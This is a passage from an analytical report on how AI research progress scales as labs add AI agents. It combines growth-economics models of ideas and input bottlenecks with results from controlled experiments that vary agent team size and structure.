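The economist Samuel Kortum used the same mathematics to explain economic growth, first in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994) and then in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997). He wanted to explain why the number of patents on domestic inventions had stayed roughly flat since the 1950s, even though American industry had employed more and more researchers and productivity had kept rising.

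In Kortum's model, researchers draw ideas at random from a fixed distribution, and an idea earns a patent only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The nth idea has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of patents after n ideas is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about 7.5 after a thousand ideas and 14.4 after a million. If the total stock of research grows at a steady percentage rate, patents arrive at a constant rate, whatever the distribution of ideas.

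Productivity growth depends on how large each improvement is. Growth can be steady at a constant rate of patenting only if each patent is, on average, the same percentage improvement however advanced the technology already is. Let P(z) be the chance that an idea is better than z. The condition is

P(xy) / P(x) = P(y)

for any current best x and any improvement factor y. Kortum shows that only a Pareto distribution, with P(z) = z^(−α), satisfies it. Technology is then proportional to the total stock of past research raised to the power 1/α. He notes that statistical estimates of this power are generally below 0.1. At 0.1, a 10,000-fold increase in the total stock would raise productivity 2.5-fold.

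If technology A is proportional to the research stock to the power 1/α, its rate of change is proportional to L × A^(1−α), where L is the number of researchers. This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = α. In this model, researchers working at the same time do not duplicate one another's work, because every draw is independent. Returns diminish only because new ideas have to beat a rising standard.

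A large enough jump in the number of agents would make those diminishing returns appear within a single period. Suppose past research amounts to a million draws, α is 10, and each agent makes one draw.

| Agents | Improvement in the best technology |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7% |
| 100,000,000 | 59% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 151% |

The improvement rises almost tenfold from 10,000 to 100,000 agents, an exponent close to 1, but only 2.6-fold from 100 million to 10 billion, an exponent of about 0.2. The curve bends when there are as many new draws as past ones, so an experiment with fewer agents would show almost no sign of the bend.

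### Thin tails and combinations

Later patent data have weakened the case for Kortum's model. Jones reports that the United States granted about 40,000 patents a year to domestic inventors in 1915, 1950 and 1985, but 186,000 in 2019, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. A text-based measure of breakthrough patents rose more than 20-fold over a century. In Kortum's model, the rise in total patents should have made the economy grow about eight times as fast, but it did not. Jones acknowledges that changes in patent law may account for some of the increase in patents.

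His alternative keeps thin-tailed distributions, such as the normal, and changes the number of draws. If ideas are recipes that combine existing ingredients, m ingredients make 2^m possible recipes. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to ln(2^m), and therefore to m. If it follows a normal distribution, the best recipe's quality grows in proportion to √m. The exponent is stable again, at 1 or 0.5, but it applies to the number of ingredients researchers have explored, not the number of recipes.

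For AI agents, this would require each additional agent to add new ingredients that the whole team can combine with those already found. Fifty ingredients can be combined into about 10^15 recipes, so a million agents would each have to assess about a billion. Jones suggests that researchers can dismiss most bad combinations almost at once, as chess grandmasters dismiss most lines of play. He also points out that research teams have grown over time, and that larger teams may be necessary to evaluate the best recipes.

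## What happens when agents multiply and other inputs do not?

Even agents that never queue and never repeat one another's work need data, chips for experiments, and people who choose the questions and judge the answers. If a lab multiplies its agents while these inputs stay fixed, each agent has less of them, and output per agent falls. The exponent on agents stays constant if agents can substitute well enough for the missing inputs; otherwise it falls towards zero and output reaches a ceiling.

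### Labour's share of income as an exponent

This report began with the Cobb–Douglas production function, Y = K^α L^(1−α), in which the exponent on labour is constant. One per cent more labour adds 1−α per cent to output, whatever the amounts of capital K and labour L. In competitive markets, labour's share of income also equals this exponent. Firms hire until the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, (1−α)Y/L, so the total wage bill is (1−α)Y.

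*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this to research. Wages make up about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development, so the paper gives cognitive labour an exponent of 0.7 and all other inputs 0.3. It then raises the combined research effort to the power λ, so the two exponents multiply. With λ = 0.5, the exponent on agents alone is 0.35, and a 10,000-fold increase in agents raises the rate of progress 25-fold instead of 100-fold. For AI, the exponent on cognitive labour may be higher than 0.7, because agents could do some of the work that labs now buy as equipment or services.

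Labour's share of income has moved little, but capital grew over the same period, so the share may not be a reliable exponent when agents multiply and capital does not. In the United States it stayed near two thirds for most of the twentieth century and has fallen by several percentage points since about 2000. Throughout that time the capital stock grew roughly in step with output, and therefore faster than the workforce. No country has multiplied its workers a thousandfold while its machines stayed the same.

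A stable labour share doesn't show that production is Cobb–Douglas. Under any production function with constant returns to scale, labour's share depends only on the ratio of capital to effective labour (the number of workers times the productivity of each). If capital and effective labour grow at the same rate, the share stays constant, even if the exponent would fall sharply once labour grew alone.

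### When agents cannot replace the missing input

Economists describe that collapse with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its capital per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of capital. When σ is 1, the function becomes Cobb–Douglas. When σ is above 1, labour and capital are good substitutes, and the exponent on labour rises towards 1 as labour grows. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the exponent falls towards zero.

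With α = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, the formula becomes Y = 2KL/(K+L). If K is fixed at 1 and L is the number of agents, output is 2L/(1+L), which is Amdahl's law with half of the work serial. The local exponent is 1/(1+L). The table compares this case with Cobb–Douglas and with σ = 5/6, where the fixed input limits output less than at σ = 0.5.

| Agents (K = 1) | Output, Cobb–Douglas | Output, σ = 5/6 | Local exponent, σ = 5/6 | Output, σ = 0.5 | Local exponent, σ = 0.5 |
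|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.39 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 0.28 | 1.98 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 0.0001 |

All three curves start with an exponent of 0.5. After one doubling of agents, output on the steepest curve is only 6 per cent higher than on the flattest, but at 10,000 agents it is 50 times as high. When σ = 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however many agents the lab adds. That limit equals 2K, so doubling the machines doubles it.

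The ceiling rises steeply with σ. With α = 0.5, it is K multiplied by 2^(σ/(1−σ)), a factor of about 5 at σ = 0.7, 32 at σ = 5/6 and 512 at σ = 0.9. An error of 0.1 in the estimate of σ could therefore change the estimated ceiling by a factor of a hundred.

Data can also be the fixed input. If a medical trial has 200 patients, a thousand agents can analyse the results in a thousand ways, but only more patients can reduce the sampling error.

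### Researchers and chips

Most estimates of σ come from ordinary industries and lie below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses another of 0.7, from American manufacturing, and calculates that economists' estimates imply ceilings of 2 to 100 times today's pace of AI software progress. In the data behind these estimates, labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold, and over that range the curves in the table nearly coincide.

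Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ inside AI labs. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the price of computing power and how much of it each lab used for research. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought much more of it per employee. This pattern gives an estimate of σ = 2.58, which would make researchers and computing power good substitutes.

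However, a researcher may need a certain number of experiments, and experiments have grown larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore reran the calculation using the number of experiments that a lab could run at the scale of its largest models. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs shifted their spending towards computing power. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments. The same 27 observations therefore support either an exponent on researchers that climbs towards 1 (before any loss from duplication) or an exponent of zero, depending on the input used.

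The weakest part of the data is the figure for research computing power. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This holds the number of frontier-scale experiments constant, so the calculation estimates the effect of an input that never changes in the data. They accept that the result could be badly wrong. The 2.58 estimate is also doubtful. If it came from the right model, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed it, but it fell to about zero. Their staff counts also include people who do no research, and they filled in many of the wages from job advertisements.

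OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough check. It asked researchers at the company what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. If the two losses would reduce output equally, and if output is Cobb–Douglas in these two inputs, then 0.7^a = 0.6^b, where a and b are the exponents on computing power and headcount and add up to 1. That gives about 0.59 for computing power and 0.41 for headcount. The headcount exponent is well below the 0.7 that wages suggest for research in general. However, the researchers were guessing about a hypothetical trade, and the calculation assumes that the exponents are constant.

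Agents also use chips, so a lab with a fixed stock has to divide it between agents and experiments. Suppose agents have an exponent of 0.7 and experiments 0.3. A lab that raises the agents' share of its chips from 7 to 70 per cent gets ten times as many agents, but its experiments lose two thirds of their chips, so output rises 3.6-fold instead of fivefold. Beyond 70 per cent, adding agents lowers output because the loss of experiments outweighs the gain from more agents. Under these assumptions, the hundredfold shift towards coding agents that OpenAI reported in July 2026 cannot continue for long unless the company keeps buying chips.

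### Weak links

Research consists of many tasks, and agents can do only some of them. Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy this way. People or machines can do each task, but the tasks are complements, so output depends heavily on the "weak links", the tasks with the lowest productivity. They estimate that machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people have, but that productivity grew because machines took over more tasks. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, better machines on the old tasks would have produced almost none of the productivity growth that the country had by 2023.

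In one simulation of future automation, economic growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but output is only 4 per cent above its old path after 20 years and 19 per cent above it after 40. These numbers are provisional because they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each industry is automated. The simulation covers the whole economy, where much of the work is physical, so it is a poor guide to how fast a software lab would progress.

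Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names three things that determine how much AI speeds up a research field: the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula that contains all three. Let q be the share of research tasks that AI can do and L the number of human researchers. However many agents a lab adds, its research output cannot exceed

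L × (1−q)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how well one task can replace another. When σ is close to 0, the limit is L/(1−q), or ten times human output if AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which comes from a model of the whole economy. It gives a much higher limit of 367 times human output. The table shows how research output approaches it.

| Agent labour, as a multiple of human labour | Research output (humans alone = 1) | Local exponent on agents |
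|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 68 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 207 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 364 | 0.005 |

A lab that measured its exponent with nine agents' worth of labour per researcher would get 0.9, and if it extrapolated from there to a million, its output estimate would be about 950 times too high. The ceiling rises from 6 times human output when AI can do half of the tasks to about 134,000 times when it can do 99 per cent.

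### Human judgement and checking

The tasks left to people in an AI lab are mostly decisions and checks. *The Novelty Bottleneck* divides this human effort into specifying the work, splitting it up, verifying the results and correcting errors, and assumes that each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Better agents reduce the hours a person spends per unit of work, but twice the work still takes twice the hours. A fixed staff can therefore oversee only a fixed amount of work, and beyond that amount adding agents does not increase output, so the exponent on agents is zero. The paper's author, Jacky Liang, acknowledges that the proportionality is an assumption and describes when it would fail. If a machine can check the results, as with proofs and well-tested code, verification no longer grows with the output. If agents learned from each decision during a task, the instructions they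 need could grow only with the logarithm of the task's size.

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported in April that AI generated 75 per cent of Google's new code, up from 25 per cent in 2024. Six months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The company tracks its models with an index built from 92 tests. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. The Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

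Writing code is only one step in changing a program. iXBT reports that engineers handed 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely to agents in September, up from 7.5 per cent in April, and that about 88 per cent still needed human editing. People also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs went wrong. If AI could do 12 per cent of research tasks alone, Tadepalli's formula would cap the gain from unlimited agents at 1.4 times human output. This is only an illustration, because code changes are not a sample of all research tasks and agents also speed up work that people finish.

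The steady index is only weak evidence that agents add little. The monthly gain was 30 per cent larger after April. The difference was not statistically significant, but half a year of noisy scores could easily hide a real speed-up of that size. Computing power was growing too, so even a clear acceleration would not have shown how much the agents contributed. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recent gains to AI that helps develop its successors.

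OpenAI's agents also do much better at some tasks than others. By October 2026 they completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Work that agents report as finished can also contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

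Checking is also scarce outside the labs. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes the validation of AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science and asks how to sustain peer review. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. Under the cap, a scientist with a thousand agents can post no more papers than a scientist with none, so the exponent on agents is zero for anyone at the limit. The total can still grow with the number of people who submit, and it rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Times Higher Education*.

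### Can the other inputs catch up?

A shortage of an input raises its price, which gives people a reason to make more of it or use less. Forethought's reply to the bottleneck argument depends largely on this kind of adjustment. Estimates of σ are usually higher over long periods than over a single year, and Cobb–Douglas describes long-run growth well. To explain this, the economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that an influx of workers at first overloads the existing machines, but firms later invent methods that suit the new mix. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks once firms can change which tasks they automate. Forethought adds that fast agents might reorganise a lab's research in days or weeks, whereas human firms took years.

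Forethought also disputes that experiments are a fixed input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. This doesn't affect Whitfill and Wu's calculation with frontier-scale experiments, because better algorithms make the largest training runs more powerful to the same degree. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of possible frontier-scale experiments has fallen over the past decade, and Forethought sees no matching slowdown in algorithmic progress. This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but σ could still be somewhat below 1, because the number of researchers grew over the same years and may have made up for part of the loss.

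Forethought guesses that σ for AI research is between about 0.83 and 1, and says the difference within that range matters little until cognitive labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But its formula gives substantially different outputs before then. A thousandfold increase in agents raises output 32-fold at σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) and 10-fold at σ = 0.83. A 10,000-fold increase raises it 100-fold and 15-fold, respectively.

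Investment can raise the ceiling, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. Mint reports that Alphabet will spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and other initiatives. In the example with σ = 0.5, the ceiling rises in proportion to the number of machines. It would therefore rise about 2.6-fold a year if the computing power of the world's chips kept growing at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the year to mid-2026. A lab that moves chips from other uses can multiply its agents much faster than that, so the exponent it observes in the first months will be lower than if it added agents gradually and bought other equipment to match.

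Labs cannot buy experienced judgement in the same way, because the number of people who have it grows slowly. They can reduce the need for it by automating more tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes in 50 per cent of attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people, which at σ = 0.61 raises the ceiling on research output about tenfold.

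The estimate comes from 96 software and research tasks, and it assumes that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. But deciding which question to study may be the last thing agents learn to do well, even though it takes little time. Tadepalli also attributes a little over half of the growth in task length to more computing power for training, so a chip shortage would also slow progress on the human bottleneck.

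## What have controlled tests with up to a hundred agents found?

Experimenters can avoid most shortages of chips and human judgement by giving each agent its own computer and scoring the results with a program. They can then vary the number of agents while keeping the task and model the same. When each extra agent brings its own computing budget, scores usually rise over the first ten or so agents and more slowly after that. In the largest of these tests, a single team of 100 agents did worse than a single team of 64, and worse than ten separate teams of ten. The tests don't give a single exponent, mainly because most of them measure output as a score with a maximum.

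### A hundred agents, arranged three ways

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, set agents 12 tasks that a program can score. Among other things, the agents wrote fast code for graphics chips, filled gaps in a formal mathematical proof and located the source of a groundwater contamination. Each agent had its own workspace and 12 hours, or six on a task about exploiting a browser flaw. Most of the agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The experiment compared three ways to use the same number of agents:

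- Independent agents work alone, and only the best result counts. This is best-of-N.
- One large team shares a forum, where any member can post and read notes at any time. Nobody manages the others, and the team's score is the best result of any member.
- Parallel teams are separate small teams, usually of ten, each with its own forum. Only the best team's result counts.

For each task, Wang and colleagues ran about 100 agents alone and about ten teams of ten. They estimated the best of N by averaging the best result from every possible group of N runs in that pool. The figures for 100 agents are therefore close to the single best run in each pool, and are less certain than the others. The table gives results for eight of the tasks.

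| Task | One agent | Best of 10 alone | One team of 10 | Best of 100 alone | Best of 10 teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph classification (0–100) | 52.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Formal proof (0–100) | 3.5 | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Gravity survey (0–100) | 9.5 | 21.0 | 22.3 | 33.1 | 34.6 |
| Groundwater source (no upper limit) | 49.1 | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Chip code, attention layer (no upper limit) | 7.3 | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
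| Chip code, vision network (no upper limit) | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Chip code, text decoding (no upper limit) | 0.72 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| Beam design (no upper limit) | 7.8 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 11.7 |

With 100 agents, parallel teams beat independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Their average score across all 12 was 10 per cent higher with ten agents and 27 per cent higher with 100. On the attention-layer task, eight of the ten teams beat the best of 100 agents working alone. The only task on which parallel teams clearly lost was text decoding, where almost every attempt failed and the agents had little to share.

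Wang and colleagues tested large single teams on four tasks: graph classification, the gravity survey, the groundwater source and the attention-layer code. Scores rose at first as the teams grew, then fell on all four tasks between 64 and 100 members. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. On the gravity survey, the team of 100 also scored lower than the best of 100 independent agents, 27.5 against 33.1.

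The evidence that a single team gets worse beyond 64 members is thin. Each task had only two runs with 64 agents and two with 100, except the attention-layer task, which had one run with 100. If size made no difference, results would still be worse on all four tasks about one time in 16. The forum for a team that large also held thousands of posts, but its index showed only the newest 100 titles and any unread ones, so a better index might change the team size at which results peak. Repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, because a single team of 100 on the attention-layer task occupied 140 high-end chips for 12 hours.

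With 100 agents, ten teams of ten did best on three of the four tasks. On graph classification, two teams of 50 did best, and both reached the maximum score of 100. With 20 to 50 agents, teams of two to six did best on some tasks. On tasks where the best team size changed with the number of agents, it increased as agents were added.

### Why ten teams beat one

Wang and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the expected best of several teams. Let B be the total number of agents and k the size of each team. If teams of size k have an average score of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the best of B/k teams scores about

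μ + σ√(2 ln(B/k))

The second term is the gain from picking the best of several attempts, which the earlier section on best-of-N derived for normally distributed scores. This gain is largest for independent agents, but their average score is low. One team of 100 may have a high average, but it makes only one attempt, so its second term is zero.

On graph classification, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The exact formula for normally distributed scores predicts that the best of 100 agents would score 81.7, and the measured best was 81.5. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula predicts 92.1 for the best of ten teams, and the measured best was 95.1. Luck added about 16.5 points less to the predicted best score for teams, because there were only ten of them and their scores varied less, but their average was about 27 points higher.

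The formula correctly predicted whether teams would win on nine of the 12 tasks. It does not work where scores cluster against a limit or many runs fail outright. On the attention-layer task, the scores of agents working alone clustered just below 12, while the formula assumes that a few would be well above it.

Teams had a higher average because members passed on what they found. Most forum posts reported an attempt and its score. In one run on the groundwater task, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best answer within ten minutes. Copying spreads a discovery quickly, but it also draws everyone to the same part of the search, and Wang and colleagues think this convergence is why large teams stop improving. Members duplicated work even when they tried to avoid it. On the groundwater task, most teams began announcing experiments before running them. In two runs where the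 announcements could be matched to submissions, a third of the announcements named settings that a teammate had tried minutes earlier.

Teams did worse with a manager. When one agent assigned all the work and the others could not talk to each other, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 on the groundwater task, below the average of 76.5 for teams without one. Workers had to wait for assignments, as in the queues described earlier.

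A leader can help, though, by passing findings between researcher agents that each work on the whole task, so that none waits for instructions. *AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement on chip-code tasks. Agents that shared findings and had specialised roles wrote code that took 1.9 to 27.5 per cent less time to run than the code of independent agents. They also beat agents that shared findings without roles, by 1.3 to 33.9 per cent. The team size was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how output changes with the number of agents.

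### When the task reverses the effect

In the Wang experiment, each extra agent added 12 hours of computing. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025, last revised in April 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues instead gave a single agent and a team the same total budget, so each team member could do less. They compared a single agent with four kinds of small team across 260 combinations, using six sets of tasks and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

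On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than one agent, but the results varied very widely. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 0.35 to 0.63, a gain of 80.8 per cent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, agents that worked separately lowered the success rate from 0.57 to 0.17, a loss of 70 per cent. With three or four agents to a team, these changes correspond to exponents of about 0.5 and −1.

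Records of individual runs suggest why. A single agent can make a wall in Minecraft in three steps: look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the item. One team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although the lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up budget that the one useful agent needed. In the finance tasks, one agent could read company filings while others followed the news or studied operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings.

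Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set on two programming benchmarks. The statistical term behind the rule is weaker than it looks because it is based on only six task sets, and they call it a directional pattern.

Their paper contains a power law for the number of turns agents take, rather than for their output. The number of turns, counting each round of reasoning and response, grows roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.724. The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, whereas a single agent needs about seven. Under a fixed budget, each turn must then be much shorter.

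In a test of teams of one to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer in some kinds of team. Both models are now old.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, report a similar rise and fall, which they call an inverted U. They had one to eight copies of the same model take turns discussing a question over three rounds, each reading everything said before. With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy tended to peak at a medium team size and then decline, but with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it only declined as the team grew.

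A longer discussion also means more text to read, so Li and colleagues padded the shorter ones with filler until all were the same length. On abstract algebra, accuracy still rose from 60.8 per cent with two agents to 72.6 per cent with four, then fell to 64.7 per cent with eight. Those percentages come from 17 questions asked three times each, so they represent 31, 37 and 33 right answers out of 51, and the peak is only four to six answers above the other scores. The decline also varied by subject, and on philosophy one model recovered as the team grew. A rise and then a fall is plausible for questions with one right answer, where Bertalanič and Fortuna also found that teams soon stop adding information, but the test is too small to locate the peak.

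### Agents and hours

Adding agents and giving each agent more time are two ways to spend a larger budget. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, fitted one formula to both. Their system, built at Meta, ran up to eight agents on 30 machine-learning competitions, each agent with its own graphics chip. The agents improved a shared collection of solutions. The score P was the system's percentile rank among the human entrants, so it can't exceed 100. For N agents after t hours, the formula is

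P = 100g / (g + 1), with g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1)

The quantity g equals P/(100 − P), the odds of beating a randomly chosen entrant. In the formula, these odds grow with the logarithm of the number of agents. After 24 hours, one agent reached the 57th percentile and eight agents reached the 72nd, while the formula gives 57 and 74. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then refitted two of the formula's three constants using runs of a newer model with one and two agents, and the refitted formula predicted the result for eight agents to within 3.6 points.

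For 100 agents running for 24 hours, the formula extrapolates to the 82nd percentile, and for a million agents to the 92nd. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested it on at most eight agents, and they chose a formula that had to level off at the 100th percentile. A power law for the odds, drawn through the results for one and eight agents, misses the result for four by about 4 points, only slightly more than the measurement's standard error, and would put a million agents at the 99th percentile. The two curves therefore nearly agree over the tested range, but at a million agents the logarithmic formula would leave about eight times as many human entrants ahead as the power law would.

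Sharing mattered as much here as in the Wang experiment. Eight agents that started afresh each time and shared nothing reached the 65th percentile after 72 hours, barely above a single agent at 63.5. Eight agents with a shared collection reached the 76th percentile.

The formula also gives the best way to split a fixed number of chip-hours. The ideal number of agents grows with the square root of the chip-hours available, so with four times as many, it is best to run twice as many agents for twice as long. Giving an agent more time helps only up to a point. In the graph-classification task, Wang and colleagues found that lone agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. The better of two agents that each worked six hours, also 12 hours in total, averaged 57.6.

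Agents stall partly because of their memory of past attempts. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, spent the same amount on one agent, on four independent agents and on four that could see one another's solutions, across four optimisation tasks. Progress tended to flatten out in all three arrangements. On a programming-contest puzzle, the average score of the four independent agents rose only 1.2 per cent over the second half of the budget. As the record of attempts grew, agents made smaller changes.

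Tan and colleagues then wiped everything except the best solution and let the agents start again from it. On the same puzzle, a team of four that restarted this way gained 9.2 per cent over its next 30 proposals per agent, while a team that kept its history gained 1.4 per cent and cost about 60 per cent more. Agents that seem to have exhausted a problem may therefore only be stuck, and an experimenter who added agents at that point would measure an exponent close to zero. The experiment had only three runs per arrangement and always used one or four agents, so we can't tell from it how the benefit of wiping the history changes with team size.

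### Extra agents or extra checking?

Coding tools now let an agent start subagents, separate agents that each do part of a job and report back. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, tested whether this produces better programs. They randomly chose 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench, in which agents build a whole program and hidden tests score it. The main agent decided how many subagents to start, and the median was 7 to 10. The last column gives the exponent on spending, calculated from the other three.

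| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with subagents | Cost ratio | Exponent on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 | 0.03 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 | 0.01 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 | 0.02 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 | 0.06 |

The gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. With GPT-6.1 Sol, more than half of the gain came from a single task on which the lone agent did very badly. Subagents cut the average run on NL2Repo from 27 minutes to 19, because its hidden tests check each module separately. ProgramBench tests the finished program as a whole, and its runs took about as long with subagents as without.

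On hard tasks, a lone agent could get part of the same benefit from a better prompt, because lone agents tended to stop as soon as their own narrow checks passed. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol by 8.8 points and almost quadrupled the cost. Adding one sentence that told a lone agent to study the original program's behaviour before writing any code raised the average by 6.7 points and cost 50 per cent more. Much of that 6.7-point gain came from a few tasks. On the median task, the sentence added only 1.3 points, while subagents added 4.9. GPT-6.1 Sol checked more without being told to, and subagents raised its average score by only 2.8 points.

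When an experiment compares one agent with ten, a difference that appears to come from the number of agents may actually come from extra checking or from starting with an empty memory. As models improve at working alone, the measured exponent can fall even if coordination among agents is no worse.

Wu and colleagues also ran teams of 1 to 32 agents on eight web-development tasks and found that the number of tokens processed per agent was lowest near eight agents. Total tokens kept rising with team size on every task. If one agent used 100,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents used 60,000 each, the team would look 40 per cent more efficient by this measure while using 4.8 times as many tokens. The measure leaves out speed and the quality of the finished application, so it doesn't identify the best team size or give an exponent on output.

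### Why the scores do not convert into one exponent

Taking the scores from the Wang experiment at face value, the exponent from one agent to a team of ten is 0.18 on graph classification (where the score rose from 52.1 to 79.0) and 0.82 on the formal proof (3.5 to 23.2). The exponents differ partly because the tasks do. The proof contained many gaps that different agents could fill, and filled gaps stayed filled, so its score is close to a count of finished pieces.

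But a single agent scores 52 out of 100 on graph classification, so adding agents can raise the score at most 1.92-fold. This caps the exponent at 0.28 for a team of ten and 0.05 for a million agents, even if every agent contributes something.

Another measure is how quickly the gap between each score and 100 shrinks as agents are added. On this measure, an exponent of 0.5 means that quadrupling the number of agents halves the gap. The table applies both measures to the same results, using a single team of ten for ten agents and the best of ten teams for 100 agents.

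| Task and measure | Exponent, 1 to 10 agents | Exponent, 10 to 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Graph classification, score | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Graph classification, shortfall | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Formal proof, score | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Formal proof, shortfall | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Measured by score, agents help far more on the proof than on graph classification, and their effect weakens as numbers grow, but measured by shortfall, they help more on graph classification, and their effect strengthens. Both measures are valid. Going from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy gives only about 6 per cent more right answers but halves the number of errors. The exponent of 0.82 is the more natural figure for the proof, because the score there counts finished pieces. It's still imprecise, because the ten teams varied so much that exponents from about 0.7 to 0.9 lie within one standard error of their average.

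The exponent also depends on the model. Several of the tasks were easier for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash than for Qwen. With DeepSeek, independent agents scored about one point higher than parallel teams on the formal proof at every budget.

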